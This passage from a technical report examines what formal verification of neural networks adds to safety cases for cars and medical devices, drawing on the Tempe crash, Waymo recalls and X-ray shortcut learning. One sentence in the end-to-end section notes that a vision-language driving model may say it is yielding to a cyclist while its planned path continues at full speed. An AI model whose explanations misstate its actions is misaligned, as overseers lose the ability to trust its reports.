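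The verdict also depends on the equations used to model the system. immrax models a network as adjusting its command continuously, whereas in the benchmarks each command stays fixed until the next one. On a benchmark with a single pendulum, three tools proved that the fixed-command version was safe, but immrax found a violation in the continuous version. Both verdicts can be right, because they concern different systems. Similarly, a safety proof based on a dry-road braking model would not cover a car braking on ice.

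### Putting a camera into the loop

All of these controllers receive exact distances and speeds. In a car, a perception network may estimate those numbers from camera images, so a complete proof has to connect the positions of the cars to the images.

One approach adds an image generator to the control loop. The generator produces the view for a given state, the perception network processes the image, and the controller acts on the result. The verifier can then treat all three as one network with a few physical inputs. VNN-COMP's cGAN benchmark of generated road views covers the generator and the perception network. The perception network estimates the distance to the vehicle in the generated image. The property requires that when the distance given to the generator varies within a small range, the estimate stays within a slightly larger one.

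The pictures measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 properties and left one open. They found the other 12 violated, even in a simplified world with five variables.

It's unclear whether the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second network misjudged a correct picture. The second network is the discriminator, trained alongside the generator to tell real pictures from generated ones, and not a car's perception system. An engineer could apply the same method to a real perception network, but would first have to check the generator against photographs taken at measured distances.

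The other approach replaces the camera and perception network with a statistical summary of their errors. Engineers run the perception network on images with known distances and record the errors in its distance estimates. They might find that the estimate is within 2 metres on 99% of images. The closed-loop analysis then adds an error of up to 2 metres to the controller's distance input. This works with a perception network of any size, because the verifier never analyses the network itself.

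The result is a probabilistic guarantee that depends on the test images, and it usually requires an assumption about how errors in successive frames are related. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat will probably miss them again in the next frame. If every miss had a cause that lasted like this, the chance of ten in a row would be close to 5%. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, so engineers have to measure errors over whole sequences.

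The generator approach avoids that assumption because it calculates the image for each state, but it covers only scenes that the generator can draw. A statistical summary can include rain, glare and dirt if the test images contain them. Neither approach gives any guarantee for a corner case missing from both the generator and the test images.

### Searching a simulator for crashes

When engineers cannot prove that the whole loop is safe, they can search for failures by running the complete driving system in a simulator. They choose the scenario's settings, such as the other car's speed and when it brakes, and score each run. For cruise control, a natural score is the lowest value that the actual distance minus the required distance reaches during the run, so a negative score is a failure.

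The search uses the score to decide where to look next. For example, the car that holds its speed can be tested from the starting positions least favourable to it. If the vehicle ahead brakes with a command of −2, the score after five seconds is about 15 metres. At −3 it is 4 metres, and at −4 it is −6 metres. Neither of the first two runs fails, but the drop in score between them is a reason to try harder braking. A search that recorded only "crash" or "no crash" would miss this difference.

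VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, automates this process. An engineer uses a language called Scenic to describe a family of scenes, such as a car pulling out from behind a parked van, with distance and speed varying within stated ranges. VerifAI picks scenes from that family, runs them in the simulator, scores each run and uses the scores to pick the next scenes. The engineer has to come up with the scenario but doesn't have to guess which combinations of distance and speed are dangerous.

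Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement learning program to choose disturbances, such as sensor errors or other drivers' actions, at each step of a run. The program gets a higher reward for causing a failure with likely disturbances than with unlikely ones, which often favours small errors that persist. If errors follow a normal distribution, ten errors of one standard deviation have a probability density about 3 × 10¹⁹ times that of one error of ten standard deviations and nine of zero. A search that counted only crashes might return the single large error, which would almost never happen on a real road.

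In the simulated truck tests by Warner and colleagues, described earlier, a search of this kind found collisions that ordinary sampling had missed. Much simpler searches sometimes work too. In ARCH-COMP, JuliaReach started a double pendulum with every angle and speed at the top of its allowed range, and the controller broke its safety rule within 18 control steps. The same trick exposed an aeroplane controller in seven steps. (The pendulum controller's name was "more robust".)

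A simulator advances in small time steps and rounds its results, so a narrow failure may be an artefact. CORA therefore repeats any failing run with reachability analysis, which confirms the failure in the equations by computing guaranteed limits on the path from that starting point. To confirm it in a real car, engineers have to recreate the scenario on a test track.

### End-to-end and vision-language models

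An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a steering command or planned path. The Udacity networks in DeepTest were small early examples. Vision-language driving models are much larger, and can also take written instructions or explain a plan in words. None of the driving benchmarks described in the VNN-COMP and ARCH-COMP reports for 2026 contains a model of this kind. The closest is the aircraft-taxiing network, but Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 has about 49,000 times as many parameters.

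These models depend on attention, and the vision-transformer benchmark measures how well verifiers handle it. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck proved 111, on networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters. A tool called ACT answered "holds" for all 200, but the designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. They had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a false "holds" would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks that year.

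Some researchers use weaker guarantees for networks that map images to actions. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, from 2026, combines training on sets with probabilistic limits on the actions a robot's network can choose. Sampling would also work on a model with billions of parameters. If one run took a tenth of a second, the 6,905 runs needed for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence would take under 12 minutes. That guarantee would cover only random changes to one scene, and a car meets a new scene every few seconds.

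Writing the property to verify is also hard. A steering command has one right value and a tolerance, but several paths around a parked van may be equally safe, so a property that requires the path to stay the same would reject a harmless switch between them. Requiring every planned path to keep a minimum distance from people and vehicles is better, but the verifier then needs their true positions, which the model never outputs. If the model picks its answer at random from several candidates, the property has to cover every candidate or be stated as a probability.

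Simulator searches avoid most of these problems because they judge what the car does. They are slower than for a conventional planner because the large model has to run at every step. At ten decisions a second, 2,000 scenarios of 20 seconds each require 400,000 runs, or about 11 hours at a tenth of a second per run. The simulator must also produce realistic camera images, because a model may miss an artificial-looking pedestrian but recognise a real one. A model's written explanation can't replace the check on the car's movement, because the model may write that it is giving way to a cyclist while its planned path continues at full speed.

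## What does a verification result add to the case that a device or car is safe?

To argue that a product is safe, a manufacturer usually writes a safety case, which breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. The claim that a car avoids pedestrians might depend on claims about its cameras, perception network, planning software and brakes. A proof about the perception network supports one of these claims, and only for the inputs the proof covers.

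How much a proof adds depends on how often the product meets the inputs it covers. Suppose a proof covers 99% of the situations a speed controller meets, and 3,000 random tests from the other 1% produce no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate in that 1% is at most 0.1%, so the overall rate is at most one in 100,000. Without the proof, establishing the same limit would take 300,000 tests with no failures. A proof about changes of 1/255 to one scan adds almost nothing, because another patient's scan will practically never fall inside the region the proof covers.

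We can also judge how useful proofs are by asking, for each known failure, whether a property that existing tools can check would have exposed it.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the labels the software gave her and the paths it predicted for her.

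| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
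| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed, so after most changes it treated the woman as stationary. When a label lasted, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

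Verifying local robustness would have helped little. A property that required the label "pedestrian" would have failed on the unaltered sensor data, so an ordinary test on a person pushing a bicycle would have found the same error. If the property only required the label to stay the same, a network could have passed by labeling the person a vehicle every time.

A property of the path prediction would have been more useful. It could require that if two objects have the same recorded positions but one was recently relabeled, their predicted paths differ by no more than a set distance. The software violated this property repeatedly in the last five seconds. The rule that discarded the history was designed into the system, not learned by a network, so engineers could have checked it without a neural network verifier.

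A closed-loop search could have found the crash too. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Its software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited any increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At its original speed, it covered that distance in 2.1 seconds. Radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before. It then held back braking for a second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. A simulated pedestrian whose label kept changing would have produced the same failure.

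But somebody has to put that pedestrian in the simulator, and a team that leaves jaywalkers out of its design can easily leave them out of the properties it verifies too. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

Much of what went wrong was also outside the software. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had designed the software not to use maximum braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The software followed that design when it did not brake hard at the end, so a proof that it matched the design would have been correct.

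### Recalls of driverless cars

Waymo's recall of 1,212 cars in May 2025 is the closest to a perception failure. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that the software sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates, and counts at least seven low-speed crashes. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* gives 16 collisions, the number in Waymo's filing. A detection property like the one in the YOLO benchmark could cover a chain across a driveway, but it would start from a photograph of one, and a developer with that photograph could first check whether the network detected the chain at all.

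Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 concerned a fault in planning. Waymo told the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that some cars had stopped for a bus and then driven on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo car was blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

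This requirement is easy to write down. Once the car has stopped for a school bus, its speed must stay at zero until the bus's lights go off and its arm folds away. An engineer could also require the new release to keep the car stopped wherever the old one did. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB can express this kind of comparison for networks. Waymo's full software is far too large to verify, but engineers could test the same condition by replaying recorded encounters with school buses.

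A later incident shows that such a proof would not have covered errors in the planner's input. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A planner proven to stay stopped whenever its input is "active school bus" could still have driven on here, because a person had supplied the wrong input.

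In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the December fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made further improvements and had received no citations since March.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers the flooding recall of May 2026, describes a car that detected potentially impassable water on a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed down and kept going. The perception system worked, and the car would have satisfied a property that required it to slow for floodwater. The mistake was in the requirement, which should have been for the car to stop.

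Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars gave other freeway hazards too much priority, failed to recognise the zone, or both. It updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. By November, California had barred its cars from freeways after further incidents, and Waymo issued two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the total as 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet.

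One of the November recalls followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. A suitable property would require the car to keep following an instruction while the officer is hidden. Like the rule about labels in Tempe, this property covers a sequence of observations, whereas most published proofs about perception cover one image at a time.

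### Chest drains and hospital markers

Medical networks have failed by learning shortcuts, features that go along with a disease in the training data but don't indicate it. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that appeared to detect pneumothorax well. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

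The table compares its results with those of another network, which detects hip fractures. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the network finds.

| Subgroup | Measure | All cases | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain | AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 |
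| Subtle hip fractures | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| Cervical hip fractures | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 91.1% |

The patients without drains matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and doctors have already diagnosed the patients with drains. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall result mostly reflected those cases. In the hip data, the 38 subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases but about a third of the misses. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later found that a pneumothorax model was more confident whenever a drain was present, in both sexes and across datasets, even for patients without a pneumothorax.

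Testing for local robustness would not have revealed this shortcut. A drain is a bright tube with sharp edges, and changing each pixel by 1/255 can't hide it. A network that relies on drains may therefore be easier to prove robust than one that relies on the faint edge of a collapsed lung.

An engineer who suspected that the network relied on the drain could define a set of X-rays in which the pixels showing the drain take any value and the rest of the image stays fixed. If the network's answer changes within that set, it depends on those pixels. Proving that the answer stays the same under such large changes would be hard for a network of this size, but painting out the drain in a few hundred images and running the network again would probably be enough to expose the shortcut.

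One kind of formal analysis could find a shortcut that nobody suspects. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe explanations that identify a small set of input features and guarantee that the network's answer stays the same when the other features vary within a stated range. If the set for a pneumothorax image contained mostly pixels from the drain, a radiologist would see the problem. Each explanation requires many verification queries, so the method has the same size limits as other proofs.

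Hospital markers are a related problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The networks could recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. If 30% of the X-rays from one hospital and 1% of those from another showed pneumonia, and the test set had equal numbers from each, a network that predicted pneumonia from the marker alone would reach an AUC of 0.78.

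A suitable property would let the marker's pixels vary and require the pneumonia score to stay almost the same. Swapping the markers between two images is a quick way to look for a counterexample. A network that passes this check could still be using other clues to which hospital took the image, such as the contrast and sharpness of the whole image.

### Averages over patients

An average can also hide a network's failure on one disease or group of patients. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds such failures in models that answer questions about X-rays. To compare patient groups fairly, it gives each group the same mix of findings and labels. Otherwise, a model could appear biased merely because one group has more of the difficult cases.

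Developers usually divide test results by recorded attributes such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures related to how the image was taken if those details weren't recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping images by the network's internal values instead. Among pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of images in the group with many errors and 84% of images in the group with few. The method did not clearly separate the subgroups in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays.

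A single proof of local robustness would not reveal a gap between groups. A developer can report certified accuracy separately for each finding and group, but still needs to know which groups to separate and which labels are correct. Many public X-ray labels come from automatic analysis of written reports, and verification does not check whether those labels are right.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

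*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors and most of the others to delays, loss of function, or physical and biochemical hazards. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

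Verifying a property of the network's output could have exposed at most the 109 diagnostic and measurement errors, or 60% of the total. The real share is probably much smaller, because that category also includes faults in sensors and conventional software. The categories are too broad to show how many recalls involved a neural network's mistake.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, specialty and period of clearance. This supports testing on patients before adding proofs about small pixel changes, though it doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls.

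### What regulators and standards ask for

The FDA clears nearly all AI devices through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route doesn't require a new trial on patients. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to describe the model and its data, report performance in relevant subgroups, and explain how they will manage risks and monitor the device in use. Under separate guidance, a manufacturer can agree future updates with the FDA in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. Neither document requires a formal proof. A manufacturer could submit one as supporting evidence, but subgroup results are more likely to reveal a failure like the one with chest drains.

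The EU's AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, control data quality, arrange human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act lists adversarial examples among the threats to address, but doesn't set an ε or require a proof. As passed in 2024, it applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly to cars, which remain under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

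The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to choose a robustness property for a neural network, apply a formal method and interpret the result. Developers still have to decide which input changes matter for their product and how much robustness is enough, so following the standard doesn't by itself show that a network is safe.

Carmakers' main safety standard, ISO 26262, focuses on malfunctions. Wäschle and colleagues describe an analysis that found learned components can't fully satisfy it, partly because some of its required techniques suit only conventional programming languages. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a sensor or algorithm can't handle a situation. Developers who follow it work to reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Every driving failure described above fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262.

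ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It calls for a safety argument that covers the data, the training, the finished model and its monitoring on the road. Formal verification can provide some of the evidence for this argument, alongside tests and simulation.

Aviation regulators have examined network proofs in more detail. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for machine-learning software. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical component, a task also used in the Collins benchmark in VNN-COMP. The report presents formal methods as one source of evidence in a wider assurance process.

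No approved medical device or road vehicle is publicly known to have relied on a proof about its neural network. Manufacturers keep much of their evidence confidential, so such a case may exist. The ACAS Xu networks, which researchers have verified many times, are not an exception, because the aviation standard uses lookup tables and researchers trained the networks as compact replacements for them.

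### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger part. The 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes combining three components. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The result may be a full proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

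Andrew Dickson replied the same year in an essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that a proof applies to a mathematical model. In Dickson's view, the physical world is too complex to model and measure accurately enough for strong guarantees, so developers would at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

The Tempe crash is a good example for advocates of verification, because a rough model would have been enough to show that Uber's planning rules fail, without simulating a lidar or predicting human behaviour. The model could represent a pedestrian as a point that moves in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and let the perception system assign any label at any moment. A safety proof is still valid if the model allows more than can really happen.

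The same model would make driving very slow. Suppose someone standing 2 metres from the car's lane could step into it within a second. To be sure of avoiding a collision, a car that brakes at a constant 7 metres per second squared could pass at no more than 14 metres per second, or 31 miles per hour. With Uber's gradual braking, the limit would be about 13 miles per hour. To drive faster, the car has to assume that people on the pavement usually stay there. The guarantee then depends on a claim about human behaviour, which is hard to establish with the certainty of a proof.

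The school-bus cases also give each side some support. The law states the rule clearly, and the fault introduced in August 2025 would appear in a simple model of a bus, a car and a prediction error. The model could also include a remote assistant who gives wrong answers, and the specification could forbid the car from passing an extended stop arm whatever the assistant says. But engineers have to think of these possibilities first. Dickson's objection is about details too complicated to model, whereas Waymo's recalls suggest that developers leave out things that would have been easy to include.

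Dickson's argument is strongest for medical diagnosis. No model generates every chest X-ray a hospital will take, with drains, markers and rare diseases in the combinations that occur in real patients. A generator trained on past scans may also reproduce the shortcut in the data.

AI systems that write proofs about conventional software help most where the rules are explicit, as with Uber's path prediction. The cases support using proofs for parts of a system with clear rules and measurable inputs, but they don't show that a proof can guarantee the safety of a whole car or diagnostic device.

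### Comparing models and finding weak regions

Verification can be useful in development even if it isn't part of the final safety argument. Two networks with the same test accuracy can differ greatly in how many properties a verifier can prove, as Wu and colleagues found with slanted digits. A developer can use that difference to choose between networks, provided the verifier has the same settings and time limit for both. The developer should also consider subgroup results, or they may choose a network that relies on chest drains for its diagnosis.

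The same comparison is useful before an update. If the old version satisfied 950 of 1,000 properties and the new one satisfies 900, the developer can examine the properties whose results changed before releasing the new version. This requires running the verifier again after each retraining.

Verifiers can also show which inputs a network depends on. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a sensitivity check that varies one input while keeping the others fixed. The smaller the change needed to alter the answer, the more strongly the network depends on that input. Checking increases and decreases separately may reveal a bias in one direction. For example, if a tiny rise in a patient's blood pressure reverses a diagnosis but a large fall has no effect, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense.

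Grese and Pasareanu also suggest generating more examples from the counterexamples and retraining the network on them. This works best when the counterexamples are realistic. If a verifier keeps finding failures at low speed on wet roads, the developer knows which data to collect. If it finds only pixel patterns that no camera would record, retraining may increase the number of successful proofs without making the car safer.

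### Setting limits for run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a system while it operates and triggers a safer response when something looks wrong. Verification can give the monitor regions of inputs where the network's behaviour has been proved. In the method that Grese and Pasareanu describe, a program groups the training inputs into clusters until every cluster has a single label. A verifier then calculates a radius around each cluster's centre within which the network always gives that label. In use, the monitor measures the distance from each new input to every centre. If the input lies outside all the verified regions, the system can slow down, hand over to a simpler controller or refer the decision to a person.

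Monitoring whether inputs stay within the verified range suits controllers with a few measurable inputs. For example, if a proof shows that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance at speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second, a monitor can switch the controller off outside that range. Monitoring works much less well for images, because almost every new image would fall outside the small verified regions and trigger the monitor. If a hospital sent every scan that triggered the monitor to a radiologist, it would gain little from the network.

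Waymo followed a similar principle, without a proof, in its interim response to flooding. While it worked on a permanent fix, it used weather information and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. A developer can restrict a product this way as soon as it knows which conditions its proofs or tests cover.

A monitor can also limit the network's output directly. In an example from Wäschle and colleagues, a conventional program determines whether a clutch may close and how much pressure is allowed, while a network optimizes how smoothly it closes. They consider this much harder for path planning because a car has so many possible paths. A narrower rule, such as braking for any solid object in the car's path, is easier to check.

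Uber disabled the Tempe Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking during automated driving, which the NTSB found removed a layer of protection. The remaining monitor was the human operator, who spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards the centre console. Uber later made the Volvo system available again.

False alarms limit how cautious a monitor can be. If a monitor checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, the car will brake without reason 3.6 times an hour on average, and another driver may hit it from behind. Engineers therefore have to test the monitor for both missed dangers and unnecessary stops, and the safety case has to cover the monitor as well as the network.
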